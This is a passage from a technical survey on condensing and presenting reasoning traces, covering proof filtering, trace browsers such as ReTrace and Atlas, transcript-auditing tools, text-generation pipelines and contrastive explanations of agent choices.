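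Merging can also go too far for a particular reader. Blom and colleagues describe a method by Horacek that takes account of what the reader knows. It leaves out trivial premises and steps but splits steps that people tend to find hard, so parts of the proof may become longer.

### Hiding steps without a label

Another approach is to let the programmer mark what readers should see. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, present a tool called xclingo that does this. In answer set programming, the programmer describes a problem as a set of logical rules, and a solver finds the combinations of facts that satisfy them. With xclingo, the programmer can attach a short text to any rule or fact. The tool builds explanations from the derivation and skips every node that has no text:

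explain(x) = the label of x, followed by explain(premises of x), if x has a label

explain(x) = explain(premises of x), if it doesn't

In the paper's main example, someone closes a switch in an electrical circuit and the bulb stays dark. In one three-line explanation, the light is off because the bulb is damaged, and the bulb is damaged because, as a hypothesis, something broke it. The programmer put the word "hypothesis" in the label. Without it, readers would mistake the program's guess for an observed fact.

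Labels can make an explanation much shorter. The circuit program has a rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Cabalar and colleagues leave this rule unlabelled, so the explanation of why the light is off at time 20 is no longer than the one for time 1. The xclingo tool also leaves out everything that didn't happen. Otherwise, the explanation would have to mention every combination of actions that could have changed the light in the meantime. As a result, xclingo can't explain why the light was *not* turned on.

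If the wine adviser's programmer labels steps 2, 5 and 7, the diner gets three lines: the wine should be white, because this is a seafood course, because Tony's Specialty is a crab dish. If the programmer labels only steps 5 and 7, the diner gets two lines, and neither mentions the crab. Cabalar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right labels can be a demanding design task. The programmer also has to choose them in advance, without knowing which fact will turn out to be wrong. For debugging, xclingo can label every rule automatically and print the complete tree.

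### Simplifying in layers

Blom and colleagues apply several kinds of filter one after another. Their system explains the conclusions of Consensus, a logic-based program that uses ship movements and written reports to detect events such as illegal fishing. It turns each proof into a graph with four types of content. *Told knowledge* comes from a user. *Background knowledge* is what the program already stores about its subject, such as the locations of ports. *Inference rules* connect premises to conclusions, and *inferred knowledge* is what these rules produce.

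The system then simplifies the graph with three rules:

- **Flatten Logic** removes steps that only join statements with "and" or repeat something the program was told.
- **Flatten Rules** removes the inference rules, on the assumption that readers can see how the premises lead to the conclusion.
- **Filter Knowledge** removes background knowledge and other content that seems less relevant.

Each rule produces a simpler layer, which the system translates into English.

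In the wine proof, step 1 is told knowledge because it comes from the diner. Step 2 is background knowledge, since the menu was on file before the diner arrived. Steps 3 and 6 work as inference rules, and steps 4, 5 and 7 are inferred. Flatten Logic changes nothing, because the seven steps contain no repetition. Flatten Rules removes steps 3 and 6, which leaves five lines. Filter Knowledge then removes step 2, which leaves four:

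> The course consists of Tony's Specialty and a wine. Tony's Specialty is a seafood dish. This is a seafood course. The wine should be white.

When Filter Knowledge deletes a node from the middle of the graph, it connects the node's premises to its conclusions, so the graph still shows what depends on what. But a background fact has no premises to connect to its conclusions. The statement that the dish is seafood now looks like a starting point, although the program derived it from the menu file.

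Blom and colleagues, who also tested which layers people prefer, want every layer to support the same conclusion. If G is the full graph, G′ a simplified one and c the conclusion, they require

G ⊨ c and G′ ⊨ c

where ⊨ means "entails". In strict logic, the four lines about the wine don't meet this condition, because they no longer include the rule that seafood goes with white wine. They meet it only for a reader who already knows the rule.

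### From fixed rules to a model's summary

These filters apply fixed rules to a recorded proof, so a program that keeps the record can restore anything they hide. In the Inference Web, users can ask follow-up questions until they reach the full proof. Readers of Blom and colleagues' explanations can go back to a more detailed layer.

The program still has to keep the original. Anyone who reconstructs the missing steps of Huang's 15-line proof from the reasons it gives will get a valid proof of 43 lines, but not the proof the machine found. A mathematician would probably be glad to be rid of the other 91 lines, but a developer who wants to know why the prover is so slow would need them.

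With a language model's summary, there may be no such way back. The model writes new sentences, and unless the developer asks for references, nothing records which part of the trace each sentence came from. A model might condense the wine proof to this:

> Tony's Specialty is a seafood dish, so a white wine would suit it.

A summary might also add something that isn't in the proof. The one about Gilbert Collard, for example, added that the acidity of white wine goes well with shellfish. A reader who saw only the summary couldn't tell that this was an addition.

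What a summary keeps depends partly on the instructions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a prompt for a concise summary of a trace, in under 250 words, that highlights "key events and outcomes". The prompt has no instruction to keep doubts or mistakes. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses one prompt to reduce a trace to at most seven steps, with an explicit instruction to remove failed attempts. These summaries are meant for other models to look up. Another prompt from the same project is used to collect the mistakes and tempting wrong turns instead, leaving out the full solution.

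Removing failed attempts from a trace spares the reader many false statements and leaves the argument for the answer unchanged. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a model's trace depend on each other, found that most of the errors in individual steps weren't used to derive the final answer. The researchers examined 30 abandoned steps by hand. In 40 per cent of cases the model had switched to a different strategy, and in another third it had corrected the mistake.

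Failed attempts in a trace show where the model had trouble. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), researchers asked people how they look for mistakes in reasoning traces, and one participant looked where the model kept repeating itself. The same participant complained that the traces were too long and had no summary. A summary would have solved that problem, but it would probably have removed the repetitions too. If a model wavers between two answers and the summary reports only the one it settled on, the reader may think the model was more certain than it was.

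Researchers could measure this loss by marking every error, doubt and abandoned attempt in a set of traces and counting how many survive in the summaries. The evidence so far is closer to a collection of examples, and it is hard to gather because companies that show summaries often hide the traces behind them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden traces from two commercial models and found that those from Claude models were about five times as long as the summaries users could see.

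The researchers then compared summaries and traces for competition mathematics problems, using 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary covered only the end of the trace, where the model was working out how to format its answer, and contained no mathematics. The researchers attributed such oddities to using a weaker model to summarise a stronger one. They also found that 9 of the 18 Opus traces stated the answer before deriving it, which raises the question of whether the derivation produced the answer. A summary that rearranged the steps into a tidy argument would hide that order. The comparison can show that serious omissions happen, but it includes too few traces to show how common they are.

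A shorter view of a model's trace can keep the original available to the reader. *ReTrace* (2025) tested two diagrams of the phases in a trace, with the raw steps still readable underneath. Participants estimated how much of the reasoning the model had spent checking its work. The median error was 14.6 percentage points for people who had only the raw trace, and 0.3 points for people with either diagram. This is a large gap, though the groups were small. The raw trace included all of the model's checking, but people had trouble judging how much there was.

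### What happens to a faulty premise

A filter may seem neutral if it adds nothing to the trace and the conclusion still follows. Tony's outdated menu file, which still lists the beef dish as crab and so makes step 2 false, is a useful test of this idea. Suppose that a filter merges steps 2, 3 and 4 into one:

2, 3 ⊢ 4

Here ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows from those on the left. The reader no longer sees that the dish is supposed to be crab, only that it is seafood. A diner who has heard about the beef will still notice that something is wrong. But if step 4 is false, then step 2 or step 3 must be false, and the merged version doesn't show which. It also omits the old menu file. As far as a developer can tell from it, the mistake could just as well be in the wine ontology, and they might waste an afternoon looking there.

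Whether the faulty premise survives depends on the filter:

| Filter | What remains | Length | Is the crab still visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Steps 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 lines | Yes |
| Step 4 and its axiom dropped | Steps 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 5 lines | Yes |
| Huang's method | Steps 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 5 lines | Yes |
| Labels on steps 2, 5 and 7 | Steps 2, 5, 7 | 3 lines | Yes |
| Labels on steps 5 and 7 | Steps 5, 7 | 2 lines | No |
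| Steps 2, 3 and 4 merged | Steps 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 lines | No |
| All three layering rules | Steps 1, 4, 5, 7 | 4 lines | No |
| The model's summary above | A paraphrase | 1 sentence | No |

The three-line version with labels keeps the faulty premise, while the five-line version with merged steps hides it.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants often failed to notice when a chain of reasoning left out a step. The researchers suggest that people assume the missing step was too obvious to mention, and so don't ask whether the premise behind it is true. They note that this can happen whether the reasoning was flawed or someone had shortened it.

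A filter can reduce the risk by treating outside facts differently from steps the program derived. It could always show the outside facts, or it could attach their sources to any merged step, for example "Tony's Specialty is a seafood dish (from the menu file, last updated a year ago, and the wine ontology)". The merged step still fits on one line, and the date gives the diner a reason to ask the waiter.

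## How does a trace browser work?

A trace browser needs every step available, because a reader may ask about any of them, but it can't usefully show them all at once. Designers therefore usually have one program record the steps and another select and arrange the part the reader wants to see.

### One trace for many tools

Pierre Deransart, a computer scientist at the French institute INRIA, worked out this separation for constraint solvers. These programs look for values that satisfy a set of conditions, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Deransart and Oliveira (2009), in *Towards a Generic Framework to Generate Explanatory Traces of Constraint Solving*, distinguish five components:

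1. The *observed process* is the program that does the reasoning.
2. The *extractor* turns the program's successive states into a trace.
3. The *filter* selects the part of the trace that a particular tool needs.
4. The *rebuilder* works out the program's states from that part.
5. The *analyser* uses the result, for example to draw a diagram.

*Design and Implementation of a Tracer Driver* (Langevine and Ducassé, 2008) includes a 12-event trace that illustrates the input to a filter. The solver introduces two variables, v₁ and v₂, each a whole number from 0 to about 268 million. The first constraint is that v₂ is the entry at position v₁ in the list 2, 5, 7. This leaves 1, 2 and 3 for v₁, and 2, 5 and 7 for v₂. The second constraint is that the two variables are equal, so both must be 2. But the entry at position 2 is 5, so the solver rejects the first constraint and the attempt fails.

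Every event has a type, such as "reduce" when the solver rules out values for a variable, or "reject" when a constraint can't hold. A developer interested only in failures can request the "reject" events and get one line. A tool that draws how the ranges shrink can request the "reduce" events and get four. Langevine and Ducassé call such a request an *event pattern*. A pattern can also pause the solver when an event matches, so that the developer can inspect its state.

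Programmers often write new recording code for every tool that needs a trace. In *On using Tracer Driver for External Dynamic Process Observation*, Deransart proposes doing this work once. The extractor should produce a *full trace* containing everything any tool might need, and each tool should then have its own filter. The full trace has to come first because a filter can't supply information that wasn't recorded. If the wine adviser's programmer thought only of diners and didn't record the date of Tony's menu file, no later filter could give that date to an auditor.

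The full trace doesn't have to be written out. Langevine and Ducassé warn that writing it out could produce several gigabytes for a few seconds of execution, which would make interactive debugging impossible. They instead put the filter next to the solver, in a component called a *tracer driver*, which passes on only the events that match a current request. In their measurements, answering a query this way was orders of magnitude more efficient than displaying the trace. But events nobody requested are lost when the run ends, so an auditor who arrives a week later needs a stored trace or has to run the program again.

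The extractor saves more space by recording only changes. Deransart and Oliveira illustrate this with a population of rabbits that follows the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The program's state is the whole list of numbers so far. If s is the state, r the action and a the entry in the trace, then at time t

sₜ = T(rₜ, sₜ₋₁) and aₜ = E(rₜ, sₜ₋₁)

where T produces the next state and E extracts the entry. From [1, 1], the state grows to [1, 1, 2], then [1, 1, 2, 3] and so on, while the trace consists only of 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The rebuilder recovers each state by adding the new number to the end of the list. But if a filter drops the 5, every list after that is wrong. Deransart therefore wants tools to be able to request the complete current state as well.

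Keeping a full trace available slows the solver down even if nobody reads it, although Deransart found that the analysis tools were often a bigger bottleneck than the tracer. No trace is complete enough for every purpose, because its designers have to know roughly what kinds of analysis to expect. *Generic Traces and Constraints, GenTra4CP revisited* (2011) discusses the opposite complaint, that a shared format for constraint solvers contains too much detail. Writing a small tracer can be less work for someone with one narrow question.

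Deransart also points out that a trace "does not explain anything", since it is only a collection of facts. To understand it, a reader needs a model of how each state leads to the next. A theorem prover's inference rules provide such a model, but a large reasoning model's text comes without one. A browser can therefore arrange the sentences in that text but can't show how one led to another.

### Moving through a proof

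In the Inference Web, the prover saves its proof in the Proof Markup Language (PML), and a separate browser displays it. The basic unit of PML is the *node set*, which holds one conclusion and any number of inference steps, each justifying that conclusion in a different way. An inference step links to the node sets of its premises by their web addresses, so parts of a proof can sit on different websites, and one prover can build on a result from another. A node set with no inference steps is an unproved goal.

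Suppose Tony's menu file lists the specialty as crab and also puts it under the heading "Seafood". The node set for step 4 (the dish is seafood) then has two inference steps. If both the wine ontology and a wine shop recommend white wine with seafood, step 6 has two as well. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues explain how to extract a single proof: choose one inference step for the conclusion, then one for each of its premises, and continue until only outside facts remain. It follows that the number of proofs of a node set N is

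p(N) = Σ p(A₁) × p(A₂) × …

where the sum runs over the inference steps of N, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the premises of each step. An outside fact with a single source counts as one. The white wine now has 2 × 2 = 4 proofs. A developer who corrects the crab entry removes two of them, and the adviser still recommends white wine because the dish is under the wrong heading.

The browser shows part of a proof through what McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva call a lens. It starts from the answer and displays a fixed number of levels, up to five in the prototype. At one level, the reader of the wine proof sees that the wine is white (step 7) and the three premises behind this (steps 1, 5 and 6). A second level adds the derivation of step 5, including the statement that the dish is seafood. The crab appears only at the third level. Five levels would be more than enough here, but in a larger proof where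 every step has two premises, they contain 31 inference steps.

Readers can choose among three display styles, called "English", "Proof" and "Dag". The last is short for directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never loop back. The sentences themselves can appear in simple English or in KIF, a notation for logic. Almost everything on the screen responds to a click:

- A premise moves the lens to the step that produced it.
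- A conclusion brings up details of the prover.
- A rule brings up a description of the rule.
- A source icon brings up details of the document that a fact came from.

The program also generates follow-up questions. It can do this without understanding English, because it offers the same question for each derived premise: how did the prover derive it? At step 7, it offers this question only for step 5, since steps 1 and 6 came from outside the prover. The answer contains step 4, which leads to a second question, and the answer to that contains the crab entry and its source. A diner who doubts the white wine recommendation can therefore trace it to Tony's menu file in two questions. The diner can't ask why the adviser didn't recommend a red, because McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva left "why not" questions for future work.

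The lens and the follow-up questions use progressive disclosure, starting from the answer and working backwards. This suits a reader who doubts a particular statement, but a reader who sees only five of a proof's hundreds of levels may not know where they are in it.

Later browsers for Proof Markup Language (PML) show proofs graphically. *The Inference Web Browser*, from TPTP, a project that collects test problems for theorem provers, lists a graphical display that highlights the path from the current step to the final conclusion. TPTP's *Probe-It!* describes another browser, which shows both a zoomable picture of the proof and its individual steps.

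Other designers gave different readers different views of the same data. McGuinness, Ding and colleagues (2006), in *Explanation Interfaces for the Semantic Web*, considered applications ranging from assistants for intelligence analysts to systems that must account for how they protect privacy. MIT CSAIL's *Varying the levels of explanation within a generic RDF data browsing environment* presents Tabulator, a browser for Semantic Web data with interchangeable panes, including an "Explanations View", a "Lawyer's View" and views of the underlying code. In one scenario, a student gets an extension on a paper because of illness.

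McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva based their requirements on earlier research and on what users said they needed. They do not report testing whether the browser helped people understand a proof or judge its conclusion.

### Dividing a reasoning trace into phases

The Inference Web browser relies on links between proof steps. A large reasoning model's trace lacks these links. *ReTrace* uses a second language model to add some structure to the trace in three stages.

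A program splits a trace from DeepSeek-R1 at the line breaks and numbers the pieces. It then sends them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, with a list of phases that earlier researchers identified in R1's traces. Gemini groups consecutive pieces into phases and smaller subphases, and gives each group a label and a short summary. Finally, the program uses the numbers to put R1's original text back in at the lowest level, below Gemini's labels and summaries, and draws the result.

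R1 reasons in four phases: it defines the problem, works out a first solution, usually checks and revises it, and settles on a final answer. In one example, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much. R1 soon concludes that she needs another $5. It then repeats the calculation, rereads the question and sets up an equation, and gets $5 each time.

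ReTrace can draw the trace in two ways. *Space-Filling Nodes* shows four coloured blocks, one for each phase, with a one-sentence summary in each. Clicking a block opens its subphases, and clicking a subphase opens the original text. The blocks start out the same size, so a phase with three lines looks as important as one with three hundred. The *Sequential Timeline* arranges the phases from left to right and sizes each in proportion to its share of the trace. This makes the order clearer, but a short phase can be so narrow that readers may overlook it or have trouble clicking it.

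Both designs follow a rule that Ben Shneiderman proposed for data displays in 1996, "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". In a pilot study, four experts (three in machine learning and one in visualisation) compared raw text, early versions of the two designs, and a diagram of nodes and arrows. All four started with the summaries and opened only what looked relevant. Three stressed that the reading order should be obvious. The researchers dropped the diagram because its arrows crossed in long traces and readers had to search for the next step.

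One expert described reading the summaries and then said, "I would just not click the other small boxes". Progressive disclosure saves time by letting readers skip details, but they may miss a mistake in a box they don't open. To open the right box, readers need some sign of trouble in the overview. ReTrace shows how much of the trace is checking and revision, which is a useful sign, but a wrong assumption in the first phase may not show up in the overview.

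The main study had 18 participants, 11 of them from computer science or engineering. Everyone used both designs and the raw text, each with a different problem: a simple sum, a question about dates in a passage on medieval history, and a logic puzzle. These are the main results, with medians for the ratings and counts of methods:

| Measure | Raw text | Space-Filling Nodes | Sequential Timeline |
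|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Checking methods they identified | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| People who found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| People who correctly judged the answer | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Confidence in that judgement (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Ease (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
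| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| People who preferred it | 1 | 11 | 6 |

The diagrams' clearest benefit was making traces more comfortable to read. Participants found the timeline significantly easier than raw text (p = 0.016) and the blocks significantly less work (p = 0.014), after correction for multiple comparisons. They also rated the diagrams much more useful, with a median of 8 out of 10 compared with 4 for raw text. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". Participants weren't significantly faster with the diagrams, perhaps because they spent time exploring them.

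The comprehension results are harder to interpret. Participants wrote somewhat better summaries with the diagrams, but the study doesn't report this difference as significant. The error in estimating how much of the trace was checking fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, but both designs displayed this share on the screen, so the measure mainly tests whether people can read a label. The correct values for two of the three problems were 65.3 and 88.3 per cent, so anyone who rounded the displayed number to the nearest whole number would be wrong by exactly 0.3 points.

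The timeline's low score for finding where the model became confident may be too harsh. Four people who used the diagrams chose the point where the model first solved the problem, which is much earlier than the official answer. One explained that the logic was already complete by then, which is a reasonable reading of the trace.

The study can't show much about whether the diagrams help people judge answers correctly. Almost everyone did so from the raw text, which left hardly any room for improvement. Repeated self-checks made some participants more doubtful. Most said they were more confident with the diagrams because they felt they understood the process, but their confidence ratings were no higher.

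Everything above the lowest level of ReTrace also depends on Gemini's labels. In the example about Betty, Gemini labels at least two passages "Correction", a category meant for fixes to an assumption or a calculation. R1 only confirmed its answer in those passages, and the scheme has a separate label for that, "Re-examine". Readers who see only the labels may think that R1 made two mistakes and repaired them. The summary of the same phase has the opposite bias, describing R1 as having "rigorously verified" its answer. Readers can check the original text, but the experts in the pilot rarely wanted to open everything. The study didn't test how often wrong labels misled anyone, and the researchers don't claim that R1's text reflects its internal computation.

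### Following a long agent run

Readers need a browser even more for software agents' traces than for those of reasoning models. The research agent in *Atlas* (2026) worked for 84 minutes on average, and each run left about 170 items, many of them publications it had retrieved. Atlas, the tool for reviewing these runs, shows them one step at a time. A card for each step summarises what the agent did and why, what it learned, and which items it used or produced. The reader can ask questions about the step or move to the next one.

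Atlas also draws the directions that the agent ruled out or postponed, and selecting one shows the reason the agent recorded. In an average run, the agent ruled out about six and postponed 22. These directions may be the most useful part of the record for someone who has to decide whether the agent missed something, though the recorded reasons may not be the real ones.

*Agent ATO* (2026) concentrates on actions. It displays a coding agent's commands on a timeline and omits labels to reduce clutter. Hovering over a command shows its name and highlights every other use of it, so repeated searches or test runs stand out. Clicking the command opens the log entry with its output. A developer can also select a sequence of commands and search for the same pattern elsewhere in the run, which is a quick way to find out whether an agent has made the same edit and run the same failing test ten times.

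Some browsers let developers intervene in a run. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, which displays the messages that several agents send each other. A developer can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. If the wine adviser were a team of such agents, its developer could change "crab" to "beef" in one message and see whether the recommendation changed. This provides evidence about causes that reading alone can't. Language models can respond differently to the same text, so the developer should run each version several times.

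User tests of these tools are small. *AgentGUI* (2026) had eight people answer questions about what an agent had done, how it had spent its time and what had gone wrong. Each person used both AgentGUI and the agent's standard dashboard, and the researchers measured how quickly and accurately they answered. Both interfaces offered the same kinds of information, so the test compared their layouts. Only two people read each run in each interface, so one unusually fast reader could change the result. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) had 20 people with experience of coding agents answer multiple-choice questions about ten runs, including where an error was and what had caused it. The researchers concluded from the accuracy and response times that their diagram worked better than the coding tool's own log.

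Other evaluations relied on opinions. *TraceView* (2026) reports feedback from five computer science researchers on the design of a viewer for agents that repair programs. The study didn't aim for statistical evidence. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts rated seven runs by scientific agents, and usability scores averaged 4.29 with a diagram and 2.51 without.

This comparison looks doubtful, because every score without the diagram is exactly 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the score with it. One run, for example, scored 2 with the diagram and 0.8 without it. Somebody seems to have calculated the lower scores from the higher ones, in which case the scores without the diagram could never have been higher.

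### Searching thousands of runs

These tests gave people selected runs to read, but developers and auditors often have to find the right runs first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that its tests of agents generate thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text. AISI usually publishes the share of attempts that succeeded, but that number doesn't show why the others failed. An agent may have lacked the ability, or the task may have been broken.

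*Analyzing long agent transcripts*, from the AI research lab Transluce, introduces Docent, a tool for this kind of search. Users can look for corrupted tasks, faults in the software around the model, and unexpected behaviour. They can combine two kinds of steps in what Transluce calls an analysis plan. A query step quickly selects transcripts or other data by fixed criteria, like a database search, and always gives the same result for the same data. In a reading step, a language model examines what the query returned.

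If the wine adviser were an agent that could buy wine, an auditor might first query the log for every run in which it spent more than £50. A model could then read those runs and pick out the ones where the diner hadn't agreed to the price. The query is reliable but can only find what the log records as data. The model can handle a vague question, such as whether the diner agreed, but may get it wrong.

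AISI offers a similar tool, Inspect Scout, and describes a procedure for using it in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. *Transect* (2026) builds on Scout and on Inspect AI, which supplies the evaluation logs. It shows a model's labels for the agent's activities on a timeline, alongside recorded events and the amount of text processed at each turn. A reviewer who notices something odd can open the original transcript from the timeline and check the labels against it.

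Runs are easier to compare in a common format. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) converts the records of different coding agents into the same kind of graph, much as Deransart wanted different constraint solvers to produce the same kind of trace. Developers can search and filter a large collection of these graphs and open any node to read the agent's text, its action and the result. A flow diagram summarises how agents move between phases of their work, so developers can check whether failed runs follow a different route from successful ones.

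When a trace browser holds thousands of runs, which ones the reader opens matters more than how the browser displays them. An auditor who reads only the transcripts that a model flagged can find the model's false alarms, but not the cases it missed. To estimate how many it missed, the auditor also has to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

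## How is a trace turned into a written or spoken explanation?

A trace browser leaves readers to work out how the steps fit together. A program that writes an explanation must decide this before writing, and must also choose what to include. Such programs usually work in three stages, which Sebastian Bader names in *Explanation-aware Computing*, a workshop volume edited by Roth-Berghofer, Leake and Cassens (2012). The *document planner* chooses the content and its structure, the *micro-planner* picks words and groups statements into sentences, and the *surface realiser* applies the rules of grammar.

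### From steps to sentences

For the wine recommendation, a document planner might pick three of the proof's seven steps. The diner has to act on step 7 (the wine is white), and step 6 (seafood courses take white wine) is the reason for it. Step 2 (Tony's Specialty contains crab) is useful because the diner can't tell this from the dish's name. The planner can drop step 3 (every crab dish is seafood). It might also add a fact from outside the proof, such as the wine ontology's recommendation of red with steak, so that the diner can see what would change the advice.

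Readers also draw conclusions from what a text omits. If the ontology also allowed rosé with seafood, a diner who read only about white wine might assume rosé was wrong. Southwick describes a 1984 analysis by Joshi and Webber of what an answer must include to prevent such mistakes. For example, if a student asks to drop a course and can't, the answer should mention that they can audit it instead.

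The planner then arranges the content. Many planners use relations from Rhetorical Structure Theory, which the linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1988. Most relations connect a main statement with a supporting one. Three are enough for the wine:

- *Evidence*: the supporting statement makes the reader more likely to believe the main one.
- *Background*: the reader needs the supporting statement to understand the main one.
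- *Contrast*: two equally important statements are alike in most respects, and the writer compares them on a point where they differ.

They form a small tree:

```
Evidence
├─ main: Have a white wine with this.               (step 7)
└─ support: Background
   ├─ support: Tony's Specialty is made with crab.  (step 2)
   └─ main: Contrast
      ├─ White goes with all seafood.               (step 6)
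      └─ Red goes with steak.                       (not in the proof)
```

The sentences follow the order of the tree from top to bottom. If space is short, the program can keep only the main point, "Have a white wine with this", and still give usable advice. Without that sentence, the diner would get only remarks about crab and steak.

Next, the micro-planner refers to the ontology as a wine guide, which means more to a diner, and joins the two recommendations with "but". The surface realiser takes care of verb forms and punctuation:

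> Have a white wine with this. Tony's Specialty is made with crab, and the wine guide recommends white with all seafood but red with steak.

For a spoken version, a speech synthesiser can read the text aloud, preferably in shorter sentences because listeners can't look back.

Suppose the diner now asks what crab has to do with it. The program finds the crab sentence in the tree, where it is background to the advice on seafood. Step 3 of the proof, which the planner dropped, connects the two, so the answer is "Crab is a kind of seafood, so the guide's advice on seafood applies."

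Bader built a similar pipeline for a meeting room that adjusts its own lights. In one example, one rule sets lamp 1 to 100 per cent because Alice is near it, and another sets it to 50 per cent to light the whole room slightly. The program averages the two and dims the lamp to 75 per cent. It stores all this in a graph, with links such as "has precondition" and "is effect of". To answer a question, the program selects part of the graph, converts it into a formal representation of the meaning, and turns that into English. It has to select both rules, because neither alone accounts for the 75 per cent.

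Bader also had 23 people use the room and write down their questions. They asked why a lamp had dimmed, when the room would react, and why a projector hadn't switched off yet. To answer the last two, the program needs timing in its trace, such as how long a projector must be idle before it switches off.

### Keeping the plan for follow-up questions

One of the first systems to go beyond printing its trace was BLAH, which Weiner described in 1980. According to Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, it kept a "user's view" of its knowledge alongside the system's own, and produced an explanation in three steps:

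1. It pruned the trace, removing whatever the user's view already contained.
2. It restructured the rest, splitting a complex explanation into smaller ones joined by linking phrases.
3. It generated English sentences.

Pruning the wine proof would remove step 3. Splitting would matter more for the adviser's full recommendation, which covers sugar, body and flavour as well as colour. Each property could have its own short explanation, instead of one long sentence giving all four conclusions and their reasons. Weiner developed the restructuring rules by studying how people explain things to each other. Southwick notes that a reader could still recover the underlying tree of reasoning from BLAH's text.

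Pruning relies on a guess about what the user knows, and a wrong guess leaves a gap in the explanation. Swartout worked on this problem with Cécile Paris and Johanna Moore in the Explainable Expert Systems project. They wanted users to be able to reply "I don't understand" and get a better explanation, even if they couldn't say what was unclear.

Turning a trace into an explanation requires a record of how the program composed its text. Some planners follow a *schema*, a standard outline taken from human explanations. Gilbert gives Alison Cawsey's outline for an electronic component, which is to describe it, explain its behaviour, then summarise. Designers often turn such outlines into *operators*, which specify when the planner may use them, what actions they require and what they achieve. For example, an operator that describes a component by analogy with another should be used only if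 the user understands the other one. Its actions are to name that component and point out the similarities. Afterwards, the program may not need to describe the new component again.

The planner starts from a goal, such as explaining a component. It chooses an operator, treats the operator's actions as smaller goals, and continues until it reaches statements that the text generator can put into words. The generator needs only those statements, but Moore and Swartout kept the entire plan. If a user doesn't understand, the program can look up its goal and the operator it chose, and try a different operator.

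One of the project's programs advised people on improving code in the programming language Lisp. It recommended replacing one command with another that worked on any "generalized variable", and it defined that term. When the user then asked what a generalized variable was, the program answered with examples, because the plan recorded that it had already given the definition and repeating it would have been useless.

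The plan also helps the program decide when to use a pronoun. While the topic is an AND gate, a component that combines two signals, the text can refer to the gate as "it". Once the explanation turns to a transistor inside the gate, "it" would mean the transistor, so the program has to name the gate again.

A language model can respond to "I don't understand" without any of this machinery, because it can write another version. But as with a model's summary, the new sentences aren't linked to steps in the trace unless the developer builds in that link, so the new version may explain different reasoning that reaches the same conclusion.

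Follow-up questions help only if people ask them. Gilbert found that explanations are common throughout conversations between people, but that users seldom asked computers for them, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer. They may not have expected useful answers. Gilbert also argues that people mostly want an explanation when something surprises them and they can't explain it themselves. A diner who sees nothing odd about white wine is therefore unlikely to ask about Tony's outdated menu file.

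### Why this rather than that?

The question can determine what an explanation includes. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason for one outcome, the *fact*, rather than another, the *foil*. In "why white wine rather than red?", the fact is white wine and the foil is red.

Programs explained their choices by comparing them with an alternative, or foil, before the current research on this method. BLAH's users could ask why one recommendation ranked above another. Southwick describes ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment program descended from MYCIN. ONCOCIN compared its own treatment plan with the doctor's, which served as the foil, and reported the most general differences.

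A foil makes questions about what didn't happen much easier to answer. Gilbert points out that there are indefinitely many reasons why another conclusion didn't follow, and most would seem irrelevant to a user. With a foil, the program can explain only what separates the two options.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, turned this into an exact filter. In a BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent, beliefs are the facts the agent stores about its situation, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has adopted. The possible plans form a tree of goals and actions, and an explanation consists of goals, beliefs and preferences that led to an action in the tree.

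In Winikoff's example, the goal is coffee. The agent can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, using its own staff card or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts, but only two remain if the user adds "instead of a colleague's":

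| Part of the full explanation | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The goal was to get kitchen coffee | No | Either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card was available | No | This made the kitchen possible with either card |
| Ann wasn't in the office | No | This ruled out office coffee, not a colleague's card |
| The agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | This has no bearing on whose card to use |
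| The agent had its own card | Yes | This made the chosen action possible |
| The agent prefers its own card to a colleague's | Yes | This decided between the two cards |

To find the relevant parts, the program looks for the point in the tree where the routes to the fact and the foil divide. It keeps the reasons for the choice made there and the reasons further along the route to the fact. It drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that a user who found one of those surprising would have asked about it instead. If the user doesn't name a foil, the program combines the answers for every possible foil:

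explanation of X = all reasons that appear in "X rather than F", for at least one valid foil F

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees with at least 20 nodes each. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

People didn't always prefer the shorter, contrastive explanation. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 participants, who read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no significant preference in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had used a spatula rather than throwing the pancake. It therefore left out that the pancake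 was ready to flip, which a reader who had never thought of throwing it might want to know.

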